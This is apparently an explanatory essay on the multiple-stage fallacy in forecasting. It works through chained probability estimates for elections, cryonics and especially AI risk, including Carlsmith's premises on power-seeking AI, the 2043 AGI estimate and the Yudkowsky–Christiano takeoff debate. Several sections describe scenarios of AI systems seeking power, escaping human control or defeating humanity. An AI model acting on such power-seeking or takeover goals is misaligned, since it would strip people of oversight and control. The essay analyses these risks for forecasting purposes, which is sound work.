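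One of the three mistakes Yudkowsky blames for results like this is failing to condition each stage on the earlier ones. Suppose ten lamps share a circuit that has power half the time, and every lamp is on whenever the power is. Multiplying ten halves puts the chance that all ten are on at less than one in a thousand. The actual chance is one half, because if one lamp is on, the others must be too. Silver knew the rule about conditional probabilities, but an imagined surprise changes people's beliefs less than a real one does. Yudkowsky suspects that Silver still pictured the Trump of August 2015 trying to collect delegates, instead of a Trump who had already beaten the odds four times.

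Another mistake is avoiding probabilities near 100 percent. For the markets to be right in March, Trump's chances at the last two stages had to be about 90 and 80 percent, which would have sounded rash to anyone who had read about overconfidence. But a forecaster who refuses to go that high can push the estimated probability of any outcome towards zero by adding stages, and a sceptic who wants a low answer will be tempted to add them.

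The last mistake is ignoring routes to the outcome that skip a stage. The "Endgame" stage in Silver's forecast was a fight at the party convention, but Trump won enough delegates beforehand to avoid one. Yudkowsky, writing before the convention, thought this mistake had played little part in the forecast, but Arbital treats the skipped stage as a flaw in it.

The market price is weaker evidence against Silver than it looks. He could consistently have given Trump a 2 percent chance overall and a 75 percent chance after four stages if he had put the chance of getting that far at 2.7 percent. He actually put it at 6.25 percent. If that was right, and 75 percent was right for the rest, the nomination had a probability of 4.7 percent. Silver's forecast was then too low by a factor of three, but the nomination should still have surprised him. Traders in March also knew how comfortably Trump had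 passed the first four stages, whereas Silver's even chances for the later stages had to cover cases in which Trump had barely passed the earlier ones.

### How small errors build up

The longer the chain, the more the answer depends on differences that people can hardly feel:

| Probability of each link | 3 links | 10 links | 20 links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
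| 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.04 |

Few people could say whether a one-off event has a 95 or an 85 percent chance of happening, but over ten links, 95 percent each gives the outcome a 60 percent chance and 85 percent each gives it 20 percent. Random errors don't cancel out here either. In Costello and Watts's noise model, with the same error rate of 0.05 as before, a link with a true probability of 0.99 gets an average estimate of 0.941. Ten such links have a 90 percent chance of all holding, but multiplying the average estimates gives 54 percent.

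There is some direct evidence that people pull their estimates towards the middle. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes studies in which students and members of the League of Women Voters estimated how many Americans die each year from 40 causes. The participants generally overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones.

The same work also gives forecasters reason to be wary of probabilities near 1. In a follow-up, people chose the more frequent of two causes of death and stated the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right 73 percent of the time, rather than the 99 percent those odds imply. At a million to one or more, they were right 90 percent of the time. Some of the pairs were likely to mislead anyone who relies on the news. For example, 30 percent of people gave odds above 50 to 1 that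 homicides outnumber suicides, which is false. Even so, a person who is 99 percent sure of each of ten links, but right about 73 percent of such claims, will give the chain a probability of 90 percent when it should be about 4 percent. Yudkowsky's warning about overly cautious probabilities is arithmetically sound, but forecasters can't use it to work out which links warrant a probability near 1.

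### Kaufman's defence of multiplying

Yudkowsky's second example was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics would work, meaning that people frozen after death could one day be revived. Yudkowsky called it an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" case of the fallacy. Kaufman responded in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016). He had made every probability conditional on nothing earlier having gone wrong, and had explained this in a footnote. For example, his probability that his cryonics organisation would go out of business assumed that society had not collapsed first.

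He left out alternative routes because he thought only one was serious, which was to scan the frozen brain and simulate it. He put the chance of physically reviving the body below 0.1 percent because the chemicals that protect tissue from ice are so toxic. He conceded more on middling probabilities. His first version included so many categories of "other" problems that together they gave a 75 percent chance of failure, and he corrected this in a later version. He was not looking for a low number, since he had decided in advance what probability would persuade him to sign up and would have done so if the product had come out above it.

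Kaufman admitted that it is very hard to imagine A, B and C happening and adjust properly for that surprise before judging D. A commenter on the reposted version of Yudkowsky's post showed how much this could matter. By the commenter's count, Kaufman's figures implied about a 3 percent chance that a person would be frozen and kept frozen successfully. If that did happen, it would probably be for a reason, such as cryonics having become a large and successful industry. Such an industry would also pay for research into revival, and the commenter thought it would reduce nine of the ten remaining risks. To condition properly on about thirty events, Kaufman would have had to find similar explanations for each unlikely series of successes.

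Nobody in the dispute doubts the chain rule, which holds for any number of links. Kaufman pointed out that businesses use it all the time with "conversion funnels", in which they estimate what share of people will go from each step towards a purchase to the next. He said this works far better than guessing the overall rate. A commenter who had made predictions for the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, recalled that its top forecasters also used the method constantly.

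A conversion funnel is an unusually easy case, though, because the company can measure each conditional probability directly by counting how many of the people who reached one page went on to the next. Someone forecasting cryonics or human-level AI has to imagine what would happen if the earlier steps succeeded. The method is reliable to the extent that the forecaster has evidence about this, and there is very little for one-off events in the distant future.

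### Out of sight, out of mind

People also misjudge whatever is missing from a list. The best-known evidence comes from a 1978 experiment by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, reported in *Fault Trees* (2012 reprint). A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the things that could go wrong with a system into branches. Engineers use fault trees to judge the safety of systems such as nuclear reactors, but the one in the experiment showed why a car might fail to start.

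One group of students saw the full tree, which had six named branches (battery, starting system, ignition, fuel, other engine problems and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". Other groups saw trees with three of the six named branches missing. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 starting failures each branch would cause. Students who saw the full tree attributed 7.8 failures to "all other problems". When the researchers removed starting, ignition and mischief, that figure should have risen to 46.8 to include the failures from those branches, but Slovic and colleagues report that it only doubled. Students assigned most of the missing failures to the three named branches that remained.

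Professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience did almost as badly. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later study of the same bias, found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased, though they still did not adjust fully. Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*. People may fail to think of the missing causes, may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or may trust the list because it looks authoritative. Russo and Kolzow concluded that the failure to think of causes was a broad threat to estimates of this kind, and that uncertainty about the branches added to it.

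Any list of routes to human-level AI includes a branch for "some other way", even if nobody writes it down. A forecaster who names brain scanning and two other routes will probably give that branch too little probability, and so make the endpoint look too unlikely. This is an inference from cars to a much less familiar subject, since a mechanic has seen hundreds of cars that would not start but nobody has seen an AI arrive by a route missing from the list.

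A second fault-tree study found that people who saw a shortened tree also thought the car less likely to fail at all. Breaking an event into the particular ways it could happen before judging its probability, known as unpacking, therefore tends to raise the estimate. A sceptic can unpack failure by listing everything that could stop an outcome, but an enthusiast can also unpack success by listing the ways to achieve it, which produces the opposite of Yudkowsky's error. If ten independent routes to a goal each have a 2 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 18 percent. If a forecaster is reluctant to go below 10 percent and gives each route that probability, the estimate rises to 65 percent. The same reluctance to use extreme numbers makes a long chain look hopeless and a long list of alternatives look almost certain to include one that works.

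### Carlsmith's six premises

Chains of this kind are common in arguments about AI. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joe Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated the chance that AI systems would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 by seeking power for themselves. He was concerned with systems that outperform the best humans at tasks which bring real power, such as science, strategy, hacking or persuasion. They would also make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to see what gaining power would do for them. His links, each conditional on the ones before it, were:

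1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems by 2070 (65 percent).
2. There are strong incentives to build and use them (80 percent).
3. It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use (40 percent).
4. Some of the systems in use seek power in highly damaging ways (65 percent).
5. This grows until humanity permanently loses control (40 percent).
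6. The loss of control amounts to an existential catastrophe (95 percent).

The product is about 5 percent. Critics have called this a case of the multiple-stage fallacy, and one of them objected that Carlsmith saw only an 80 percent chance of anyone even trying to build AI agents. That critic misread the link, which is about incentives for a much more demanding kind of system. But the estimate is sensitive to the individual figures. Raising the first five to 80, 90, 60, 80 and 60 percent, none by more than 20 points, would give about 20 percent.

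Disagreements like that tend to shift a person's estimates in the same direction at every step. Someone who expects AI's abilities to jump suddenly will think that power-seeking is hard to prevent and hard to stop once it starts. Carlsmith's 40 percent for humanity losing control applies only to worlds where preventing power-seeking turned out to be harder than he thought likely. In those worlds the pessimists have been right so far, so he should give more weight to what they expect next. Readers can't easily tell how much more weight he gave it. By May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent.

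Routes that skip a link probably matter less here. AI systems that were each harmless alone might still take control as a group, for example, without any single system having been hard to make safe. A forecaster can allow for such cases by asking what share of all the ways to reach the outcome would pass through every link:

P(outcome) = P(chain) / P(chain|outcome)

Carlsmith's estimate rises from 5.1 percent to 6.4 percent if 80 percent of such catastrophes would involve all of his premises, and to 10.3 percent if only half would. The correction is large only when the links describe one very specific scenario, and Carlsmith's are fairly general.

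### Ten links to 2043

A more extreme product came out of an essay contest that Open Philanthropy held in 2023. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, multiplied ten probabilities and got 0.4 percent. By transformative AGI they meant AI that can do nearly all valuable human work, including physical work, for less than $25 an hour, and that is already in use on a large scale. They had relevant experience: Sanders worked at OpenAI and had done well in several forecasting competitions, and Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK. Their links were:

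| What has to happen by 2043 | Probability, given the links above |
|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running it costs under $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail it | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
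| War does not derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% |
| A severe depression does not derail it | 95% |

They anticipated the objection and wrote that any framework with ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". The geometric mean of their ten probabilities is about 58 percent. It would have to be 79 percent to reach 10 percent overall, and 93 percent to reach an even chance. They denied ignoring parallel paths, arguing that the steps were too generic to exclude many routes. They also denied failing to condition each step on the earlier ones, and their conditional estimates did differ from their unconditional ones, in both directions. They thought that a world on its way to transformative AGI would build chip factories much faster than today's world does, but would also face more risk of war, because a country like Russia might lash out if it saw a rival about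 to pull ahead.

The order of the links makes some of these figures hard to interpret. The estimate for war is conditional on the algorithms, robots and chips all arriving by 2043, and in most such worlds war has already failed to prevent them. If the 46 percent for chips allows for the chance that a war over Taiwan shuts the factories, then the 70 percent for war counts some of the same failures again. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders noted that the chip link might make more sense after the derailments, but said the order mattered little for 2043. That is reasonable for the total, because removing all five derailments raises it only from 0.4 to 1.1 percent.

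Most of the result comes from the cost of running the AI. They estimated that the human brain performs between 10^20 and 10^21 operations a second, and gave an 80 percent chance that AGI would need between a ten-thousandth and ten thousand times as much. They also estimated that computers were about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than brains and would improve at most about a hundredfold in 15 years. The cost link would therefore hold mainly if AGI needed far less computation than a brain. In that case, each artificial worker would also need fewer chips, so producing enough should be easier. They listed computing needs as the biggest uncertainty in the chip link too, so 46 percent may be too low an estimate for that link if the cost link has already held.

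All ten links run until 2043, and no event has settled the whole chain. But by December 2026, progress in AI has put much of their case on the first three links out of date. They gave the algorithms link 60 percent when AI had made rapid progress on "a limited number of narrow tasks". General-purpose models now do a wide range of skilled work on computers. Driving, where practice is slow and expensive, was one of their main examples of the difficulty of learning, and they thought it "not obvious" that AI drivers would match humans on cost and quality by 2043. Waymo now carries paying passengers without a driver in several American cities. Their case on the cost link is also partly out of date, since AI does many kinds of desk work for much less than $25 an hour. That still falls short of nearly all human work, and the links for robots, mass production and the five derailments remain open.

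Setting the links for algorithms and learning to 1 and keeping the other eight figures raises the product to 1.7 percent. Setting the cost link to 1 as well raises it to 10.4 percent. Even that is probably too low, for the reason that applied to Trump after four stages. A forecaster who has seen three links go faster than expected has learned something about the people and money behind them, and should also revise the figures for robots and chips.

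Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had themselves expected a much higher number. They wrote that the result surprised them and that they had been wrong until recently. The contest's judges had put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between about 10 and 45 percent. When a direct estimate and a product differ by a factor of 25 or more, one of them is badly wrong, but as with the two Istanbul estimates, the mismatch does not show which. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders trusted the product, but they could have used the gap to look for links where they had been too cautious. The cost link, at 16 percent, was the obvious place to start.

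### Bentham's Bulldog and the 2.6 percent

The argument resumed in 2026 over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed it and put the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment from misaligned AI at 2.6 percent. AI is misaligned if its goals conflict with what people want. He named five ways the world could escape and gave each a probability, on the assumption that the earlier ones had failed:

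- Nobody builds superintelligent agents (10 percent).
- Ordinary training makes them safe enough (70 percent).
- Researchers find better methods that do (70 percent).
- A near miss alarms people into shutting the AI down (60 percent).
- The AI turns out to be unable to defeat humanity (20 percent).

The chance that all five fail is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6 percent. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky also works, replied that this was the multiple-stage fallacy. Bentham's Bulldog had expected this objection. He said he had explicitly conditioned on the failure of the other stages, and that the comparison with Silver failed because Trump's early successes had made his later ones very likely. He argued that misaligned AI is different because disaster is far from guaranteed even after several protections have failed.

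Harms accepted that reasoning in stages is sometimes good, but accused Bentham's Bulldog of all three mistakes Yudkowsky described. His best evidence is about the failure to condition one stage on the one before it. Bentham's Bulldog supported the claim that researchers would find better methods by citing reinforcement learning, which trains an AI by rewarding good behaviour. But the chain reaches that stage only if ordinary training, which already relies heavily on reinforcement learning, has failed. Harms thought it more natural to merge the two stages, for which Bentham's Bulldog's estimates imply a 91 percent chance that alignment succeeds. If the merged figure were 70 percent, the final risk would be 8.6 percent.

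Harms later added a correction after a reader suggested that Bentham's Bulldog had used "RLHF" (reinforcement learning from human feedback) to mean ordinary alignment methods in general. Harms conceded that much of his criticism of that technique might then fail. But the double counting would get worse, because if the stage for ordinary training already covers every familiar method, the next stage has to rest entirely on methods that don't yet exist.

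On middling probabilities, Harms objected to a remark that many steps were considerably uncertain if one took "the outside view on each step", meaning a judgement from general experience without studying the details. In his example, humanity has to survive superintelligence in 2026, then in 2027, and so on for a hundred years. If 99 percent feels like a modest figure for each year and is used throughout, the chance of surviving all hundred is only 37 percent. Splitting survival into stages makes it look unlikely, just as splitting doom into stages makes doom look unlikely, so the choice of what to split can determine the answer before anyone has produced any evidence.

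Harms then used the method himself. He wrote that for a near miss to save the world, the AI has to do something frightening, and people have to notice, unite against it, win, and ban the technology more or less permanently. At 80 percent each, these steps have a combined probability of about 33 percent, whereas Bentham's Bulldog had judged the stage as a whole and given it 60 percent. Putting 33 percent into the original chain raises the risk from 2.6 to 4.4 percent. This is a useful check on the 60 percent estimate, but every objection that Harms had just made applies to it too. For instance, a ban might be much more likely than 80 percent once people have united against an AI and beaten it.

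Harms's complaint about missing routes is partly about what the 2.6 percent measures. The routes he listed were deliberate misuse, a single rogue system among many safe ones, and a gradual loss of human influence without any attack. Bentham's Bulldog had estimated misuse separately, at about 8 percent. His 2.6 percent is a pathway forecast, and quoting it as the total risk from AI mistakes it for an endpoint forecast.

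Harms would replace the five stages with two: people might not build superintelligence, perhaps because a near miss frightened them, and if they do build it, things might still be fine. He thinks anyone who puts the risk below 5 percent, given that someone builds it, is overconfident or uninformed. Under Bentham's Bulldog's figures, that risk is 2.9 percent. But if nobody shut a misaligned system down, it would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8, or 7.2 percent, which is above Harms's threshold. So the two disagree partly about whether to count a shutdown after a near miss as a reason for optimism about superintelligence or as a case of not building it.

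## The view that end states are easier to foresee than routes

An end state is always at least as probable as any one route to it, but it can be harder to predict. In the brain-scan example, the pathway has a probability of 0.21, so someone who bets against it has a 79 percent chance of winning. Human-level AI arriving by any route has a probability of 0.605, so someone who bets on it has only about a 60 percent chance. People who put more trust in endpoint forecasts therefore also need to argue that some end states are nearly certain even though nobody can tell how the world will reach them.

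### Incentives attach to the result

In a 2016 review of AI timelines for Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser argued that it is probably easier to forecast a capability than the technical solution that will provide it, because the economic incentives for the capability are stronger. For example, it should be easier to predict how much computation a dollar will buy in twenty years than which computer architecture will provide it.

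Most customers want cheap computation and don't care how the chips work, so if one design stops improving, spending moves to another. Deep learning, the method behind most recent progress in AI, began to spread quickly on graphics processors that engineers had built for other purposes. Someone forecasting the price of computation by extending its past trend would not have needed to foresee this use of graphics processors.

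### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Yudkowsky often uses chess to make a related point. He and Soares give the example of a person playing Stockfish 17, a chess program far stronger than any human, in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* on their book's website. The person can't predict Stockfish's moves, because that would require being at least as good at chess as Stockfish, but can easily predict that Stockfish will win.

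Suppose the person could guess each of Stockfish's moves half the time. The chance of guessing forty in a row would be less than one in a trillion, but Stockfish would still be almost certain to win. A wrong guess doesn't make the win less likely. If anything, a surprising move suggests that Stockfish's search found something the person missed. In the terms used earlier, q is close to 1, because if the predicted line of play doesn't happen, nearly every other line Stockfish might play also ends in a win.

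Yudkowsky and Soares apply this to superintelligence. They argue that the smarter an AI is, the harder it is to predict what it will do, and the easier it is to predict that it will get to wherever it is steering. This leaves open where it is steering, whereas in chess the rules settle that, since both players want checkmate and only one can have it. Critics of the analogy ask why an AI would be playing against humanity, why all humans should count as one player and all AIs as the other, and whether "winning" means killing everyone or just having more resources. The chess example supports the claim that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, but not the claim that it would decide to. In *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, a largely favourable review of the book, Lincoln Quirk accepts the first claim but is less persuaded of the second.

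People are also confident about Stockfish because chess programs have been beating strong players for decades. Nobody has a record like that for superintelligence.

### Easy calls and hard calls

In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares divide predictions into easy calls and hard calls. If the laws of physics seem to allow something, they consider it a relatively easy call that somebody will eventually do it, but a hard call when. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Book Review* quotes these passages at length and highlights their shortest statement of the idea: "Pathways are harder to predict than endpoints." Yudkowsky and Soares think that what happens to everyone if somebody builds superintelligence soon can be an easy call, though they do not claim to know how the headlines about AI will read in two years or ten.

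Quirk quotes two of their everyday examples. A lottery ticket will almost certainly lose, even though nobody knows which numbers the buyer will choose or which will be drawn. An ice cube in a glass of hot water will melt, even though nobody can calculate where each molecule will end up. They write that in such cases "we know where almost all paths lead".

We can predict that a lottery ticket will almost certainly lose, and that ice will melt in a warm room, because we can in effect count the possibilities. The lottery has a fixed number of combinations, and physicists can show that at room temperature the molecules have vastly more ways to be arranged as water than as ice. Nobody can count the possible futures that contain a superintelligence. Quirk objects that the comparison with physics suggests the certainty of a natural law.

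He also listed the book's uses of the phrase "easy call". Some of the calls rest on known odds or long experience, such as the prediction that Stockfish will beat the reader. Others rest entirely on argument, such as the prediction that a superintelligence would repurpose the Earth and leave no survivors. One of the calls was wrong. In 1972 anyone would have predicted that Vesna Vulović, a flight attendant, would die when her plane crashed, but she survived. Yudkowsky and Soares include her as a reason for hope. Mowshowitz, who agrees with most of the book, would put "probably" before "dies" in its title.

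### When many routes help

An end state is likely to come about if several routes lead to it and can fail independently, people keep wanting it, and there is some evidence that it is possible.

Independence matters most. Suppose that each route to a goal has a 20 percent chance of working. In one version, the routes are independent. In another, there is a 60 percent chance that a single obstacle blocks every route, and if there is no such obstacle, each route works half the time. Any one route still has a 20 percent chance, because 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, but the chance that at least one works is very different:

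| Number of routes | Independent routes | Possible shared obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 49% | 35% |
| 10 | 89% | 40% |
| 20 | 99% | 40% |

In general, if s is the chance of a shared obstacle and r is each route's chance of working without one, then with n routes

P(end state) = (1 − s) × (1 − (1 − r)^n)

The probability can't rise above 1 − s, however many routes there are. A forecaster who studies each route separately and finds that each has a 20 percent chance can't tell which column applies. Several of the disruptions Muehlhauser listed for AI could hold up many routes at once: an end to Moore's law, a shortage of easy discoveries, the collapse of society, or a decision not to go ahead because of safety concerns.

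The last of these would also remove the incentive. If work on a goal has a 5 percent chance of succeeding each year, it has a 92 percent chance of succeeding within fifty years. But if the backers have a 10 percent chance of giving up for good after each unsuccessful year, the chance that the work ever succeeds is about a third.

Evidence that an end state is possible can come from nature or from calculation. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* describes how Armstrong and Anders Sandberg took a 1980s design for self-replicating space probes, added a procedure for taking planets apart, and worked through the physics. They argued that humanity would be able to launch a project to colonise the entire reachable universe within decades. Such a calculation can show that a project is possible, but not that anyone will want to pay for it.

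### Birds and flapping wings

Human flight met all three conditions. Birds showed that something heavier than air could fly, and people tried for centuries to copy them. Leonardo da Vinci drew machines with flapping wings in the late 1400s, but the aeroplane the Wright brothers flew in December 1903 had fixed wings and propellers. Someone who predicted in 1500 that people would fly by flapping wings would have been right about the end state but wrong about the route. The attempts could also fail separately, so the Wrights were unaffected when Samuel Langley's aeroplane crashed into the Potomac nine days before their flight.

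The date was harder to predict. Leonardo's idea of a flying machine took four hundred years to come true. According to Quarter Mile's *The Timeline*, the New York Times published a piece 69 days before the Wrights' flight claiming that a flying machine would take one million to ten million years. The piece was right that a flying machine would eventually exist, but wrong about the date by at least a million years.

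Flight is also an example people choose because it worked. Birds were weaker evidence for human flight than they now seem, since a bird weighs far less than a person and doesn't need an engine. Looking at an end state that seemed just as likely but did not arrive helps show whether the three conditions are useful for forecasting.

### Faster than sound

In the 1960s, mass supersonic travel seemed easy to predict. Military pilots were already flying faster than sound, airliners had been getting faster for decades, and the Soviet Union, the United States, and a British-French partnership were each developing a supersonic airliner. Congress stopped funding the American project in 1971. The Soviet Tu-144 carried passengers for less than a year. Concorde carried them from 1976 to 2003, but only two airlines bought it, and nearly all passengers still travel slower than sound.

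The three separate projects all faced the same physics, so their chances of success were not independent. An aircraft flying faster than sound creates shock waves, which add drag, so it burns more fuel. The shock waves also reach the ground as a sonic boom, and in 1973 the United States banned civil supersonic flights over land. Design changes could reduce these problems but not eliminate them.

Concorde showed that supersonic passenger flight was possible, but the incentive was weaker than it looked because most passengers preferred cheap tickets to saving a few hours. Muehlhauser's argument works for cheap computation because low cost is part of his forecast. It works much less well for a capability that people would like but won't pay extra for.

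In *Not even wrong*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans gives a simpler example, comparing two machines that both looked like toys. The Wright brothers' aeroplane could fly about 200 metres, and the Bell Rocket Belt could stay up for 21 seconds. Six years after the Wrights' first flight, Louis Blériot flew across the English Channel. The rocket belt burned almost a litre of fuel a second, so half an hour in the air would have taken nearly two tonnes, and lifting that extra weight would have taken still more. Evans writes that sixty years later, rocket belt flights had reached only 30 seconds.

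Evans's test for an impractical invention is whether anyone knows what to do next to improve it, which is a question about the route. Someone forecasting an end state needs to know enough about the possible routes to notice if they all run into the same obstacle, even without knowing which route will succeed. This weakens the claim that end states are easier to predict than routes, because the hardest part may be the same for both forecasts.

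### Dates, checks and second readings

Even a good forecast of an endpoint may give little information about timing. If a goal has a 5 percent chance of being reached each year and nobody gives up, success is eventually certain, but it has a one-in-ten chance of coming within about two years and a one-in-ten chance of taking more than 45. Muehlhauser's 70 percent interval for a machine that could do most human jobs ran from 10 to 120 years. He quoted a survey of the hundred most-cited living AI scientists, whose median date for an even chance of such a machine was 2050, with a standard deviation of 110 years.

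Muehlhauser suspected that people with no idea when a technology will arrive tend to guess 10 to 50 years, because a sooner date seems rash without a clear path and a later one seems overconfident. Judging by eye from a chart of published AI forecasts, he thought the median forecast date had been moving about a year later every year. In his own forecast, he ruled out the next ten years partly by considering the route, listing abilities that AI still lacked.

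It can also be unclear which event a forecast's date refers to. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks thinks people make wildly wrong predictions about when a technology will be able to do something because they mix up the time scales on which technologies develop and spread. Cheap air travel came decades after the first aeroplane flight and Blériot's Channel crossing, and a forecast that "people will fly" could refer to any of the three.

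A forecaster who makes a vague prediction can later choose its most convenient meaning. Concorde fulfilled a prediction of "supersonic passenger travel" but not one of mass supersonic travel. Without a date, even the prediction of mass travel can never be proved wrong, because someone may still build a cheap, quiet supersonic airliner.

The most serious objection is that an endpoint forecast may offer nothing to check until it is too late. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who run an AI company and so have a stake in the dispute, raise this objection against Yudkowsky and Soares in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025). The objection doesn't depend on who makes it. People who can foresee an end state can usually foresee something on the way to it. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it will be next month. Someone who expects a new virus to infect millions of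 people within five months should have a rough figure for the second month.

Defenders reply that some end states are more predictable than what comes before them. If a radioactive atom has a half-life of one minute, nobody can do better than a coin toss at predicting whether it will have decayed after a minute. But the chance that it won't have decayed after an hour is less than one in a billion billion. The reply is correct, but physicists know the half-life from measuring huge numbers of atoms of the same kind. Defenders also point out that scientists can forecast the climate of 2100 but not the weather two months ahead. This example is weaker because the climate is an average, and the forecast for 2100 comes with forecasts for 2040 and 2070 that people can check.

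### The dispute between Yudkowsky and Christiano

In September 2021 Yudkowsky argued about this at length with Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. Christiano expected AI to become steadily more useful and to transform the economy before it became capable of taking over the world. In his version of a slow takeoff, world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, compared with the usual 3 or 4. Yudkowsky expected the economy to stay roughly on trend until an AI abruptly killed everyone.

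He compared the change to a nuclear reactor. If each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times as large as the last, the number of neutrons falls to about 1/22,000 of its starting value after 10,000 generations. If the factor is 1.001, the number grows about 22,000-fold. A tiny, smooth change in the factor can therefore change the reactor's output enormously, and an observer who watches only the output before the factor passes 1 will see nothing alarming.

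Christiano objected that Yudkowsky kept claiming that past events, such as the success of the Go program AlphaGo, had vindicated him and surprised people like Christiano. If so, Christiano argued, their views should also lead to different predictions about the next few years, and he offered to bet on almost anything. He was willing to accept that their predictions might not differ, but said that Yudkowsky should not then claim credit for predicting events well.

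Yudkowsky replied that he and Christiano would both forecast the near future by extending the same trends, so they might find little to bet on until the world began to end. He also said that if Christiano thought the future was more predictable than he did, Christiano could publish his forecasts for the next five years without an opponent and take the credit if they came true.

Christiano answered that forecasts from one side would not show whose view deserved more trust. He wanted both Yudkowsky and himself to give probabilities for a batch of surprising events. If Christiano gave each of eight events a 4 percent chance, Yudkowsky gave each 12 percent, and none happened, the result would favour Christiano by a factor of 2. If one happened, it would favour Yudkowsky by a factor of about 1.5.

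They did find a few differences. They agreed that a year of 10 percent world growth caused by AI would look like Christiano's view coming true, but they could not find an equally clear early sign for Yudkowsky's. Christiano also expected investment in AI to rise into the trillions of dollars, with revenues on a similar scale. Yudkowsky said his model more or less ruled this out, so his view did have some implications for the years before the end.

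The clearest disagreement was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16 percent chance that an AI would be capable of winning a gold medal by the end of 2025, and Christiano gave less than 4 percent. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached the gold-medal score. The result favours Yudkowsky on that question, since he had given it more than four times the probability that Christiano had.

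The gold medal is some evidence that AI's abilities can jump ahead of the trend, but hardly any about what a superintelligence would do. Yudkowsky gave 16 percent because he thought theorem-proving could improve a lot if somebody put more effort into it, which a person could believe without expecting AI to kill anyone. Christiano thought a gold medal could come well before AI had a massive effect on the economy, and he was mainly surprised by the date.

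Christiano was right that Yudkowsky can't count an event as support for his view if the rival view gave it the same probability. For the same reason, critics can't count years of ordinary progress against Yudkowsky if he also expected them. They can count the absence of catastrophe against him, but that evidence builds slowly. If a view implied a 5 percent chance of catastrophe each year, the probability of ten years without one would be about 60 percent. Those ten years would be only weak evidence against the view, even compared with one on which catastrophe was impossible.

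The reactor example also shows that Yudkowsky's forecast lacks a way to measure how close a sudden change is. When Enrico Fermi's team built the first reactor in Chicago in 1942, they measured the neutrons as they added each layer of graphite and uranium, and used those measurements to work out in advance which layer would start the chain reaction. Yudkowsky acknowledged that AI has no such measure. Some trends might look smooth all the way to the end, he said, but nobody has watched this happen on other planets, so nobody knows where on those trends the sudden changes would come.

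## The view that writing out the route improves judgement, and how it fared in tests

A forecaster who writes out a whole route will almost certainly get parts of it wrong. Some people recommend doing it anyway because they think the work improves judgement even if events take a different route. They usually use scenario exercises, which are structured attempts to describe in detail one or more ways the future could unfold. Since the 1980s, researchers have tested how scenarios affect people's forecasts, confidence and decisions. Writers often confuse these three effects, but the results differ for each.

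### Preparing for several futures

Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, helped popularise scenarios in the 1950s and 1960s by writing accounts of how a nuclear war might start and what might follow. The oil company Shell took up the method in the late 1960s and became famous for it after responding well to the sudden rise in oil prices in 1973. By 1981, 38 percent of Fortune 1000 companies reported using scenarios, as Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues note in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (2014).

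Scenario planners generally deny that they are making predictions. *The current state of scenario development* (2007), a catalogue of scenario techniques, gives the usual reason, which is that the future is uncertain, so people must prepare for several plausible futures and not just the one they expect. Arie de Geus of Shell described the purpose as "changing minds, not making plans". In *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking* (2021), Tetlock and Scoblic describe the planners' view that there are too many possible futures to assign probabilities to, so people can only ask which are plausible.

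Suppose a port is considering a new rail line. If the line would pay for itself whether trade grows, shrinks or moves to other goods, the port can build it without knowing which will happen. On this view, the three scenarios are useful even if none of them comes true, so a tiny probability is no objection to a scenario.

Planners have not always kept probability out of scenario planning. *Debate Over Alternate Scenarios Replaces Forecasts At Shell U.K.* (Beck, 1984) describes managers who began by choosing the three or so "most likely" scenarios and then debated them. That choice required at least a rough comparison of the scenarios' probabilities.

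### Why Kokotajlo writes whole stories

Kokotajlo, lead author of AI 2027, makes a bolder claim for scenarios, since he does want to know what will happen. His August 2021 scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", came closer to events than he had expected. In Collier's interview *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026), he said that he starts from the present, writes his best guess about the next year, treats that guess as settled and continues from there. He accepts that a full story is far less likely to be true than a few specific claims, and he recommends writing stories in addition to ordinary forecasting.

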